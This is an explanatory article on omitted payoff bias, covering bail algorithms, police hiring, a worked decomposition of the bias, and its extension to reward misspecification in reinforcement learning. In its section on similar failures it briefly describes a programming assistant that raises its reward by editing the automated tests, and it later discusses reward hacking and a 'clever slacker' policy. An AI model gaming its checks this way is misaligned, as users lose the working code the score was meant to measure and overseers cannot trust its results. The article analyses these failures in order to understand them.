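# Omitted payoff bias: when an AI system optimises a measure that leaves out part of what its adopter wants

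## What an omitted payoff is, and where the term comes from

An omitted payoff is something that the user of a decision system cares about but the system's objective leaves out. The standard example is pretrial release in American courts. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge must decide whether to jail the defendant until trial or release them on a promise to return, on conditions such as a location monitor, or on cash bail. New York law directs judges to focus on the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. A developer can train an algorithm on old case files to predict that risk, and set a cut-off above which it recommends detention. Even if the predictions are excellent, the judge may also care about omitted payoffs, such as whether the defendant will hurt somebody while free or whether the jail fills up with members of one racial group. If the algorithm doesn't account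 for these, it can make a bad recommendation from an accurate forecast. A researcher who overlooks them can also wrongly conclude that the algorithm decides better than the judge.

In this example, the court is the adopter, the person or organisation that uses a system and whose aims the system should serve. The algorithm is the agent, which is anything that chooses, ranks or recommends on the adopter's behalf, from a simple predictor with a cut-off to a language model. The prediction and cut-off together form a decision rule, which maps what the court knows about a case to an action. The label is the recorded outcome that the developer trains the algorithm to predict, here whether past defendants missed a court date. It is also a proxy, the measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of everything the adopter wants.

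Developers train some AI systems, including language models, by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out behaviour and receives a numerical score for it. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Where human judgements are too slow or expensive to collect for every attempt, developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements and supply the score. A reward function can be just as incomplete as a label. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, write that the objectives designers give AI systems often specify only part of the goals of the "principal", the economist's word for the person on whose behalf an agent acts.

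The payoff function is a rule that expresses what the adopter wants by giving a value to each decision together with its result. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the idea with rain. A person leaving for work has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but its usefulness depends on the weather, so the person needs a forecast. A policymaker in a drought who considers paying for a rain dance needs to know whether the dance causes rain, because it has no other value. In their notation the payoff is π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the decision and Y the outcome, and they class the judge's release decision as an umbrella problem. The framework assumes that π is known, which can cause problems. If the commuter also hates carrying things and leaves umbrellas on trains, a payoff function that includes only dryness will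 favour taking the umbrella too often, however good the forecast is.

Kleinberg and colleagues' worked example is hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. These operations cost roughly $15,000 each and bring months of painful recovery, while the benefit builds up over the patient's remaining years, so surgery on someone who dies within the year is largely wasted. They trained a model to predict death between one and twelve months after the operation, then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible people of middling risk. The swap would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year, but postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived. Survival is also only one part of the payoff. If the patients nearest death were also in the worst pain, the swap could take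 relief away from those who most needed it. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this omitted payoff, before the term was in print, by looking at visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections, none of which varied significantly with predicted mortality.

### The term and its two uses

Later writers credit the term to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2017), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. The study compared judges' release decisions with those of an algorithm. This comparison was difficult partly because judges may care about more than the single variable the algorithm predicts. For example, they may care about racial inequities, or about violent crime more than crime in general.

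The name "omitted payoff bias" echoes omitted variable bias, a standard concern in statistics. Suppose a researcher asks whether a drug speeds recovery, and younger patients are more likely both to receive it and to recover anyway. If the data do not record age, the researcher will get the wrong answer. In causal inference, bias comes from omitted variables correlated with the outcome. A forecast used to make a decision needs only a low error, not causal coefficients, so this concern matters less, and the harmful omitted variables are those correlated with the payoffs.

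The phrase is a little older than the 2018 article. *Productivity and Selection of Human Capital with Machine Learning* (Chalfin, Danieli and colleagues, 2016) refers to "what we call omitted payoff bias". Ludwig and Mullainathan co-wrote both papers, but the papers use the phrase somewhat differently, and the difference matters for reading later work.

In the bail study, the bias could distort the comparison between the machine and the judge. The researcher scores both on the outcome the machine predicts and finds that the machine does better. But some of the judge's apparent errors may have been deliberate. For example, she may have released a man with a fairly high risk of missing his court date because he posed no danger to anyone. Rambachan (2022) makes the general point that systematic prediction mistakes are hard to uncover because researchers know neither the decision maker's preferences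 nor the information she had.

Chalfin and colleagues were concerned with a design flaw. An organisation ranks its workers on several criteria, but an algorithm predicts performance on only one of them, so following the algorithm could leave the organisation worse off by its own standards. In their main case, police hiring, they used records of 1,949 officers hired in Philadelphia in the 1990s. They estimated that replacing the 10 per cent of officers with the worst predictions with officers from the middle of the range would have reduced police shootings by 4.81 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 8.82). Choosing whom to replace by the department's own ranking would, if anything, have raised shootings slightly. The public also wants its police to prevent crime, but the data held no direct measure of that, so Chalfin and colleagues could not tell whether using the algorithm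 would help or harm crime prevention. Proactive officers may stop more people and so use force more often, in which case screening out the risky recruits would also screen out some effective ones. Alternatively, officers whom residents trust may both use less force and solve more crimes.

They worried less about their other case, choosing which teachers to keep after a trial period, where the algorithm predicted gains in pupils' test scores. If a school district accepts test scores as the measure that matters, the measure leaves nothing out. The danger is also small if teaching critical thinking goes along with teaching the tested material, and it is greatest where one kind of performance crowds out another.

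Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, restated omitted payoff bias as a misalignment between the objectives of an algorithm and those of the human decision-maker. They write that nearly all machine learning algorithms simply predict an outcome, while a judicial decision often depends on much more than one outcome. They treat the false conclusion that the algorithm outperforms the judge as "a related danger". Their version is the closest to what alignment researchers mean by an incomplete reward. Omitted payoff bias can be defined as the error in comparing or choosing decision rules that comes from leaving out part of the adopter's payoff function, which covers both the misalignment and the false conclusion.

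The two uses are still worth keeping apart because either can occur without the other. A judge who reads a flight-risk score and then weighs the danger of violence herself may decide very well, but a study that measured only missed court dates would still underrate her. Conversely, a hospital can install a system whose objective omits something the hospital wants, without anyone claiming that the system outperforms the doctors. The fixes also differ, because a researcher can correct a comparison afterwards by measuring the omitted outcomes, as the bail study did, whereas a developer has to change the objective or leave the omitted part to a person. Ludwig and Mullainathan recommend starting from a model of what the decision-maker wants.

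### Why the gap is wider in sentencing than in bail

*Judging facts, judging norms* describes courts that use factual predictions of reoffending as a basis for normative judgements about bail, sentencing and probation. Such predictions cover more of what the judge should consider at some stages than at others. A defendant awaiting trial has not been convicted of the charge, so punishment has no place in the bail decision, and the law largely limits the judge to predicting whether the defendant will return to court and whether they will endanger the public. A good predictor of those outcomes covers most of what the judge should consider at that stage.

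At sentencing, which comes after conviction, the likelihood of reoffending still counts, but so do the gravity of the crime, the offender's culpability and personal circumstances, remorse, and society's sense of what the offender deserves. Many judges also consider whether the sentence will deter other people from committing the same crime. These other factors are not facts about the offender's future conduct. For example, a seventy-year-old man who has emptied a pension fund probably has a tiny risk of rearrest, so a tool that predicts rearrest will rate him as an ideal candidate for leniency. Few judges would agree, and a more accurate estimate of his risk would not bring the tool's rating closer to their judgment.

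Ludwig and Mullainathan think this difference helps to explain why so much recent research has focused on pre-trial release. But by a count they cite, courts in 28 American states were using algorithms in sentencing decisions, and seven more states had at least one county that did.

Even in bail, whether a payoff is omitted depends on whose aims count, so a claim of omitted payoff bias is incomplete unless it names the adopter. New York's law directs judges to consider failure to appear. Public danger is an omitted payoff for a judge who also worries about new crimes, but to a court administration that holds strictly to the statute, the algorithm omits nothing and the judge has added an aim of her own. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, make the same point about hiring and university admissions. They doubt that there is a correct answer, apart from people's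 preferences, to questions such as whether a university should select for academic performance, later employment or alumni donations.

### Failures that look similar

Several other faults produce the same complaint, that the system did not do what people wanted, and call for quite different repairs.

Omitted payoff bias differs from ordinary prediction error, which better data or a better model reduces. An omitted payoff remains a problem even when the forecast is perfect. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe an exercise from the late 1970s that shows prediction error, in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those guesses and what the defendants had done was about 0.2. The judges were trying to predict the right quantity but mostly got it wrong.

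Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the outcome the adopter cares about. A court may want to know who commits crimes, but its files record who gets arrested. Random errors in the record would largely cancel out, but research cited in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggests that the gap between offending and arrest is not random. Label bias distorts something the developer tried to measure, whereas a payoff can also be omitted because nobody tried to measure it.

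Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for the cases that earlier human decisions let through. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant whom a judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have come to court. Similarly, employers see the job performance only of the people they hired. An omitted payoff is something the adopter wants that the algorithm's measure leaves out. A developer could have a complete record of court appearances for every defendant in the city and still know nothing about violence. The two problems are easy to confuse in practice. When a judge releases someone whom the algorithm rates as risky, the data don't show whether she saw something in the courtroom that is missing from the files or was pursuing an aim that the measure leaves out.

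An externality is a harm to others that the adopter does not count. For example, a retailer's routing software sends delivery vans down a quiet residential street to save four minutes, and the retailer does not mind. The software is doing what the retailer wants, so the residents' grievance is against the retailer, and a more complete version of the retailer's objective would not help them. The same routing would be a case of an omitted payoff if the retailer did care about the street but had left it out of the software's objective.

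A system can also exploit a flaw in the scoring. For example, a programming assistant rewarded for the share of automated tests its code passes might raise its score by editing the tests. The company then doesn't get even the working code that the score was supposed to measure. The bail algorithm is different because the defendants it releases do tend to come to court, which is what its label stands for, but the judge wanted other things as well.

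The last of these failures can occur even when the reward function is complete. Suppose a firm trains a cleaning robot and rewards it for removing dirt, but in every training home the dirt is in the kitchen. The robot may learn to head for kitchens. In a house with a muddy hall, it would then drive past the mud. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns a goal other than the one its reward expressed. Training in more varied homes might help, but rewriting the reward would not.

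### Older relatives

Management scholars had described the problem in human organisations long before. Kerr (1975) gave it the title that people still quote, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. An updated version, Kerr (1995), opens by observing that most organisms learn which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". A typical case is a university that promotes lecturers for their publications and hopes for good teaching. The comparison with machines is close but imperfect, since a lecturer may teach well anyway, out of pride or conscience, while a predictor trained on missed court dates has no such motives. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), three of whom worked on the bail study, borrowed Kerr's phrasing in *The Inversion Problem* to complain of algorithms that "predict one thing, while hoping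 for another".

Boettger and Greer (1994) dispute Kerr's word "folly". In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argue that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward structure that looks inconsistent may be a sensible way to do so. Their argument partly applies to algorithms. A court may knowingly buy a tool that predicts only flight risk and leave the rest to its judges. The omission is then a division of labour, but it becomes a defect when the judges start to follow the tool on matters it was not built to cover.

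Goodhart's law is the other common reference. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People now apply the law to any measure used as a target. The law concerns the effect of pressure on a measure, but an omitted payoff can cause harm without any pressure. For example, a bail algorithm that ignores violence can give bad advice on its first day, before anyone has adapted to it. Pressure can make the harm worse through over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy up past the point where the adopter's true payoff begins to fall.

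## How the missing term changes which decision looks best

Even without such pressure, an omitted payoff matters because it enters the comparison between two decision rules as a simple added term. In the bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues start from a judge with two concerns: crime by the people she releases, and the cost of jailing the others. Let R be 1 if she releases a defendant and 0 if she jails him. Let y be 1 if he would commit a crime while free and 0 if he would not (y could equally stand for a missed court date). If a crime costs a and a stay in jail costs b, the measured payoff from one case is

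−a·y·R − b·(1 − R)

Releasing a defendant who has a probability p of offending leads to an average loss of a·p, and jailing them leads to a loss of b. A judge with no other concerns should therefore release everyone whose risk is below b/a, which is also the right cut-off for a risk tool.

Now suppose the judge attaches a further value v to releasing a particular defendant, for a reason that has nothing to do with crime or the ordinary cost of jail. He might be the only carer of a disabled parent. Her true payoff is

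−a·y·R − b·(1 − R) + v·R

For most defendants v may be zero. It can also be negative, for example if the judge thinks that releasing a man accused of a brutal assault would insult his victim.

To compare the algorithm (rule 1) with the judge (rule 2), a researcher averages the payoff over all cases under each rule. Write E for that average, and R1 and R2 for the two rules' decisions. The added term is separate from the rest, so the comparison splits in two:

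true difference = measured difference + E[v·R1] − E[v·R2]

The last part, E[v·R1] − E[v·R2], is the omitted payoff bias. A defendant whom both rules release adds the same v to both averages, and one whom both rules jail adds nothing to either. The bias is therefore the extra value of the people whom only the algorithm would release, minus the extra value of the people whom only the judge would release.

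### An example with four types of defendant

Suppose there are 100 defendants, 25 each of types A, B, C and D, and each crime does 1 unit of harm. The algorithm and the judge each release 50 people and jail the other 50, so the harm of jail doesn't affect the comparison. The algorithm ranks defendants by risk and releases types A and B. The judge releases types A and C because she places an extra value of 0.25 on releasing each type C defendant.

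| Type | Risk of crime | Measured value of releasing one | True value of releasing one | Algorithm | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 | release | release |
| B | 20% | −0.20 | −0.20 | release | jail |
| C | 30% | −0.30 | −0.05 | jail | release |
| D | 40% | −0.40 | −0.40 | jail | jail |

The algorithm's choice results in 7.5 expected crimes, 2.5 from type A and 5 from type B. The judge's choice results in 10, 2.5 from type A and 7.5 from type C. On the measured payoff the algorithm does better by 2.5, and a researcher would report that the judge allows a third more crime than she needs to. But her 25 type C releases also add 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 of value that the measure leaves out. When that value is counted, the algorithm does worse by 3.75, and if the court can release exactly 50 people, the judge has picked the best 50.

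The ranking flips when 25·v exceeds 2.5, or when v exceeds 0.10. This threshold is the gap in risk between types B and C, multiplied by the cost of a crime. The researcher's conclusion is therefore wrong if the judge values the release of a type C defendant at even slightly more than a tenth of the cost of a crime. A researcher who cannot observe v can still calculate the threshold and ask whether a judge could plausibly value release that much.

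Even when the missing term reverses the ranking, the judge's rule may not be the best one available. Suppose b is 0.25 and the court may release as many people as it likes. The algorithm's rule then has a true payoff of −20 (7.5 crimes and 50 jail stays), and the judge's has −16.25. Releasing types A, B and C would be better than either, with a payoff of −15. The extra value raises the right cut-off for type C from a risk of 25 per cent to 50 per cent but leaves the cut-off for type B unchanged, so the judge was wrong to jail type B.

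### When leaving the term out does no harm

The bias vanishes if v is the same for every defendant and the two rules release equal numbers, because both rules then gain the same total from v. Neither condition is enough alone. In the four-type example, the release rates were equal, but the comparison still went wrong because v varied. If v is the same for everyone but the release rates differ, leaving it out is the same mistake as setting b too low, since the judge gains v whenever she releases and forgoes it whenever she jails. With b at 0.25, adding type C to the algorithm's releases appears to lose 1.25, because 7.5 expected crimes outweigh the 6.25 gained by avoiding jail. If every release carries an extra value of 0.10, the same change gains 1.25.

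The omission also doesn't affect the comparison when both rules treat the affected cases alike. If only type A defendants carried the extra value, it would cancel however large it was, since the algorithm and the judge both release all of them. It would also cancel for type D, whom both rules jail, but the comparison could then hide a mistake the rules share. If releasing a type D defendant carried an extra value of 0.50, type D would be the best group to release, and both rules would be wrong to jail them. The comparison between algorithm and judge would still be correct. A researcher who only wants to know which of the two does better could therefore ignore the omission, but it would matter to a developer trying to build a good rule.

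The value of v can vary a good deal from person to person without biasing the comparison. When release rates are equal, the bias is the covariance, across defendants, between v and R1 − R2. If five sole carers are type B and five are type C, the two groups offset each other. A bias can also distort the margin without changing the ranking. If the 0.25 belonged to type B instead of type C, the measured lead of 2.5 would understate the algorithm's true lead of 8.75.

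### Facts that predict crime and facts that matter for themselves

Judges notice many things that no risk tool records, but many of these are not omitted payoffs. A useful test is whether the judge would still care about a fact if she knew for certain whether the defendant would offend.

Suppose the type C defendants have steady jobs that the court files don't mention, and that because of those jobs their true risk is 15 per cent, though the files suggest 30. The judge asks about work in the courtroom and releases types A and C for that reason alone. She can expect 6.25 crimes, against 7.5 under the algorithm, so she wins on the measured payoff without any help from v. The measure counts the crimes that people go on to commit, whatever the algorithm forecast, and the effect of the jobs is already inside y. Adding a v for employment would count it twice. The algorithm has made a prediction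 error here, and the cure is to record employment. (The researcher still has a selective-labels problem with the type B defendants, whom the judge jailed.)

But the judge may also care about the job itself, because a man who spends three weeks in jail may lose it and his children may go short. She would then want to release him even if she knew y exactly, so this concern belongs in v. The same fact can both help predict y and matter to the judge in itself, so a list of what judges pay attention to won't show which payoffs the measure omits.

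To tell a judge's mistakes from her values, researchers have to decide in advance which facts may affect her payoff directly. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) allow this for a few recorded characteristics, such as the defendant's age or the severity of the charge. Everything else, including what she learns in the courtroom, may affect only her forecast of whether the defendant will return to court. They call this a "preference exclusion restriction". Without it, she could value every combination of characteristics differently, so any pattern of decisions would be perfect under some set of values and no decision could count as an error. In the example, a researcher who sees the judge prefer type C to type B could always suppose that v for type C is above 0.10.

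The restriction allows for anything the judge might know but for little variation in what she might want. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe their results as a joint test of whether the judge mispredicts and whether they have guessed correctly which characteristics she values. They rerun the test under several guesses.

They also work out when a wrong guess would matter. A family circumstance that the files don't record, such as marriage, threatens their conclusion if it makes the defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to jail him, or if it does the reverse of both. In the first case, she releases high-risk people on purpose, and her choices look like bad forecasting. The type C defendants in the example fit this case, since they carry both a higher risk than type B and the extra value. If marriage instead makes a defendant more likely to return and the judge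 more inclined to release him, she is sympathetic to the same people the algorithm ranks as lower risk.

### The same split for an agent trained by reward

A bail judge makes one decision per case, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning usually makes a chain of them, each of which affects the situations it meets next. Researchers call the agent's decision rule a policy, and each situation a state. The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect over time, usually with later rewards discounted a little. If

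true reward = training reward + missing reward

then the return splits in the same way, because it is a sum of rewards. The true difference between two policies is the difference in training return plus the difference in missing return. The missing reward plays the part that v·R played for the judge.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when a flipped ranking is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. With a v of 0.25 for type C, the algorithm's rule and the judge's rule are two such policies. Skalse and colleagues show that leaving out only terms that seem unlikely to cause trouble usually cannot rule out a flipped ranking. If the set contains every policy, including those that act partly at random, then two rewards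 that do not rank all policies identically can avoid conflict only if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same return.

The reason is that a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Two rewards that are not equivalent put different relative values on some behaviours, and randomised policies let the agent shift between behaviours by amounts as small as it likes. Some shift will therefore be a gain on one reward and a loss on the other. This is true even when only type A defendants carry the extra 0.25, a case that seemed safe because the algorithm already releases them first. Suppose one rule releases all of types A and D, and another releases all of type B, 24 of type C and one of type A. Expected crimes are 12.5 under the first rule and 12.3 under the second, so the second looks slightly better. It is actually worse by 5.8, because releasing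 24 fewer type A defendants loses 6 in extra value and the reduction in crime recovers only 0.2.

No sensible court would consider either of those rules, which limits what the theorem implies in practice. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the set of policies is finite, or contains only policies that never randomise, some reward pairs that differ in a non-trivial way never conflict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes advantage of this. It describes the definition as particularly strict and proves one of its own guarantees for a set of just two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy. It is therefore more useful to ask whether an omission reverses the ranking of policies that training might produce.

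One family of missing rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Suppose a designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and the missing reward for moving from s to s′ is γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. For a delivery robot, the potential might be closeness to the destination. The missing reward for the first step is γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). For the second step, discounted once, it is γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁), and the terms in Φ(s₁) cancel when the two are added. If the sum continues indefinitely and Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the robot started. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same, as it does when v is the same for every defendant.

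The result goes back to Ng and colleagues in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets out the converse, that only terms of this form (apart from a change of scale or a constant) are sure to leave the best policies unchanged if the designer knows nothing further about the environment or the original reward. A robot driving in a circle can earn a positive bonus on some steps, or even on every step, but it can't profit by looping because the discounted total of the bonuses is the same for every policy. The same paper explains this to correct the common misstatement that driving in a circle earns no bonus.

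A potential-based bonus acts as an early estimate of how promising each state is. In that respect it resembles the steady job, which matters to the judge only because it predicts good behaviour. The amount of harm to a pedestrian, by contrast, depends on the route the robot takes, so no potential can account for it.

### When the training reward cannot tell two actions apart

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a result about a policy that is already the best possible one for its training reward. Proposition 3.1 says that such a policy is strictly worse than the best achievable under the true reward if there is a state and an action that meet three conditions:

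1. The action is optimal in that state under the training reward.
2. The action has a positive advantage under the missing reward. That is, taking it once and then following the policy earns more missing reward than following the policy throughout.
3. The policy reaches that state with a probability above zero.

Under the first condition, taking the action loses no training reward, and under the second, it gains some of the missing reward, so its true value in that state is higher than the policy's. By a standard theorem of reinforcement learning, a policy that does not take such an action can be improved. The third condition ensures that the improvement matters, since a better choice in a state the agent never reaches adds no value.

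The first two conditions can hold together only if at least two actions are tied for best under the training reward. If only one action were optimal, the trained policy would always take it, and an action has no advantage over a policy that always takes it. The policy must also at least sometimes take a tied action that is worse on the missing reward.

Suppose a user asks a language model for an answer in a table. Each whole answer counts as a single action, and the training reward is 1 for a correct answer in any format, but the table is worth a further 0.2 to the user. A model that always answers correctly and uses a table half the time earns the full training reward of 1 and an average true reward of 1.1. A model that always answers correctly in a table earns a true reward of 1.2, but its training reward is also 1, because the training reward omits format, so training does not favour it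 over the first model.

Xu calls the model that ignores the format a "clever slacker" and says it takes the path of least resistance. The proposition proves that a policy which favours the easier answer loses true reward while its training score stays perfect. It doesn't prove that models will favour the easier answer. A reward that scores two answers equally doesn't push the model towards either, so if models do favour the easier one, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in habits from earlier training or in how the training procedure searches.

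A tie is enough for harm but not necessary. The bail algorithm ranks type B strictly above type C, so the proposition doesn't apply, but the algorithm still chooses badly. An alternative action improves the policy whenever it gains more in missing reward than it loses in training reward. Replacing a type B release with a type C release loses 0.10 on the measure, so the extra value v has to exceed 0.10. If types B and C both had a risk of 20 per cent, the loss would be zero, and any positive v would make type C the better choice.

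Ties are common when an automatic check gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because there are usually many ways to write a right answer. A reward model that produces scores with many decimal places will rarely give two answers exactly the same score, but it may give many answers nearly the same score. The break-even value is then small but not zero.

Ties also make an omission easy to repair and easy to reintroduce. Xu's Proposition 3.2 shows that when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one strictly better. In the example, a bonus of 0.01 for using a table would make the table the only optimal choice, even though the user values it at 0.2. An accidental error of 0.01 in the other direction would make the model stop using tables. The error would barely change the training score, since Xu also shows that if no single reward changes by more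 than ε, the best attainable values change by at most ε/(1 − γ). The loss in the missing reward has no such bound, because it depends on how much the user values what was left out and not on the size of the error.

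## Testing for omitted payoffs in bail decisions and prescribing

In the example, the judge placed a known extra value of 0.25 on releasing a type C defendant. Real judges don't state such values, and court files don't record them. The bail study therefore listed the payoffs that judges seemed most likely to care about and checked how the algorithm did on each. Several later studies instead assume limits on what a decision maker cares about, then test whether any aims within those limits could justify the decisions.

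### The New York comparison

Kleinberg and colleagues started from about 1.46 million arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. In 758,027 of these cases, a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. The researchers trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The model used the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race, to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date if released.

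The study then simulated a rule that releases the same share of defendants as the judges did, starting with those at lowest predicted risk. Failures to appear fell by 24.7 per cent. The rule could instead hold failures to appear at the judges' level and jail 41.9 per cent fewer people. The study often calls failure to appear "crime", so readers can easily mistake the headline result for a fall in offending.

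The simulation has a selective labels problem, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, and the data don't show how those people would have behaved if released. A simple solution is to assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with a similar file. This is too optimistic if the judge jailed him because of something she saw in the courtroom.

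New York judges work shifts on a rotating calendar, and lawyers have little influence over which judge hears a case. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. Within the same courtroom and type of shift, lenient and strict judges should see similar defendants. A researcher can therefore take the people whom lenient judges released and let the algorithm jail more of them, riskiest first, until its release rate matches that of the strict judges. Everyone the algorithm leaves free was released by a lenient judge, so their behaviour is on record and the researcher can compare it with the strict judges' results.

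Data from lenient judges also narrow the range of possible misconduct among defendants whom stricter judges jailed. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) sets out the bounds formally. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of those released miss court. Nobody knows whether the other 10 would have missed court, so the total if all 100 had been released is between 12 and 22. A strict judge with similar defendants releases 70, of whom 6 miss court. Between 6 and 16 of the 30 people she jailed would then have missed court, a rate of 20 to 53 per cent, compared with 0 to 100 per cent without the lenient judges' data.

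In New York, the algorithm still had a 14.4 per cent advantage under the study's most pessimistic assumption about the defendants whose behaviour nobody observed. Hidden information about flight risk therefore could not explain the whole gap between the algorithm and the judges.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that judges seem to treat noise as signal. But a fact that doesn't help predict court attendance may still matter to a judge for another reason, so this conclusion also depends on whether the study left out something the judges wanted.

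### Violence, race and employment

The most obvious omitted payoff was other crime, especially violence. But the rule trained on failure to appear also cut violent crime by about 15 per cent, and the study found reductions in every category of crime it examined. A rule that does better than another on each of several outcomes also does better on any weighted sum of them with positive weights, so the researcher doesn't need to know how much a judge dislikes violence compared with missed court dates.

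The algorithm does better than the judges on those outcomes, but a court must still choose which algorithm to use. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained the model on the gravest crimes (murder, rape and robbery), the resulting rule cut those crimes by 57 per cent and failures to appear by only 3 per cent. Two algorithms trained on the same data can each improve on the judges yet select different defendants for jail. A court that adopts the one trained on missed court dates because it also reduces violence may be giving up most of the possible reduction in grave crime. These figures also rely on arrests, which are an imperfect record of offending.

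Race required a different check, because a judge may object to the racial make-up of the jail population regardless of the effect on crime. The study measured that make-up and then added constraints. Under each constraint, defendants are ranked by risk within their racial group, and people from each group are jailed only up to a set share.

| Release rule | Change in failures to appear | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
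|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Algorithm, no constraint | −24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Algorithm, matching the judges' racial shares | −24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Algorithm, equal release rates for all groups | −23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |
| Algorithm, the lower of the judges' share and the group's share of defendants | −22.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% |

Black and Hispanic defendants together make up 90.1 per cent of those the algorithm jails without a constraint, against 88.9 per cent of those the judges jail. The abstract's claim that the gains can come with smaller racial disparities is therefore true only of the constrained rules. The constraints reduce the gains only slightly, however. Requiring equal release rates lowers the gain from 24.7 to 23.0 per cent, probably because it mostly changes decisions about people near the cut-off, whose risks are similar. A judge who wanted to avoid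 widening racial disparities could have achieved nearly all of the improvement, so that aim does not explain her results.

The New York files did not show whether a defendant had a job or a family to support, so the study used an older data set covering 3,488 defendants in eight jurisdictions. Here the omission mattered, because employed people made up 41.8 per cent of those the unconstrained algorithm jailed, against 28.2 per cent of those the judges jailed. For every 100 people jailed, the algorithm would therefore jail about 14 more employed people than the judges would. If a court values keeping an employed person out of jail at v, the omitted payoff bias is about 14·v per 100 people jailed, and the algorithm improves on the judges only if its measured advantage exceeds that amount. Adding a constraint on employment removed the algorithm's excess of employed people in jail.

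An unconstrained algorithm can therefore do worse than judges on something they care about, even when a constrained version would not. The employment check found a problem only because somebody had recorded employment decades earlier. A judge may release a woman because a place in a drug treatment programme has just opened up, and the files may not mention the opening. Nobody has a full list of payoffs, and researchers can test only those they have thought of and can measure.

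Matching totals is also an imprecise way to respect an aim. A constrained rule could jail as many employed people as the judges did, but jail single parents where the judges jailed people who live alone. The race and employment results come from different data, so the study could not impose both constraints on the same defendants to see how much of the gain remained.

### Looking for decisions that no aims could justify

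Rambachan's test needs only the exclusion restriction described in the previous section, not a list of payoffs with a value for each. Under that restriction, the judge can give any relative weight to jailing someone who would have come to court and releasing someone who would not.

The test relies on a property of cut-offs. Suppose a judge correctly estimates each defendant's risk of missing court and releases everyone whose risk is no higher than t. Then in any group, the people she releases have an average risk of at most t, and the people she jails have an average risk of at least t. So the people she releases in one group cannot miss court at a higher rate than the people she jails in another group would have.

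For example, suppose that 40 per cent of the people a judge releases from one group miss court, and the bounds show that at most 25 per cent of the people she jailed from another group would have missed court if released. No cut-off t fits both facts. She could have had fewer missed dates with the same number of releases by releasing some of the second group in place of some of the first. If her payoffs may depend on race and age, her cut-off may differ for each combination of the two, so the test compares only defendants who match on both.

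Rambachan proves that the exclusion restriction is not enough to show that a judge made mistakes without bounds on the missing outcomes. If those outcomes could take any value, the researcher could always suppose that the judge foresaw perfectly who would miss court. Even if the algorithm predicted exactly the outcome the judge cares about, a study would still need both the restriction and the bounds to call her decisions mistakes.

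He applied the test to the 25 busiest New York judges, who heard 243,118 cases during the bail study's period. Splitting defendants finely by their recorded characteristics would have produced 134,062 types, with about four cases in each. He therefore trained a model on the outcomes of defendants released by other judges and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. He then looked for judges whose released defendants in the upper bands missed court more often than their jailed defendants in the lower bands could have if released.

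With a correction for testing many judges at once, the results were as follows.

| What may affect the judge's payoff directly | Judges who fail the test |
|---|---|
| No characteristics | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Race | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Race and age | 20% (5 of 25) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% (8 of 25) |

The row with the most failures is one that allows extra aims. This is possible because Rambachan rebuilt the risk bands for that row, so its test is not simply a looser version of the ones above it. The figures are lower limits on the share of these 25 judges who make systematic mistakes, and they do not show that the rest of the 25 predict well. They also may not represent the sample's other 240 judges, who heard fewer cases. Rambachan found similar results when he counted a new arrest as well as a missed court date.

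The judges who failed had underreacted to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Each judge's largest error involved defendants near one end of the risk scale, and most of these errors concerned Black defendants.

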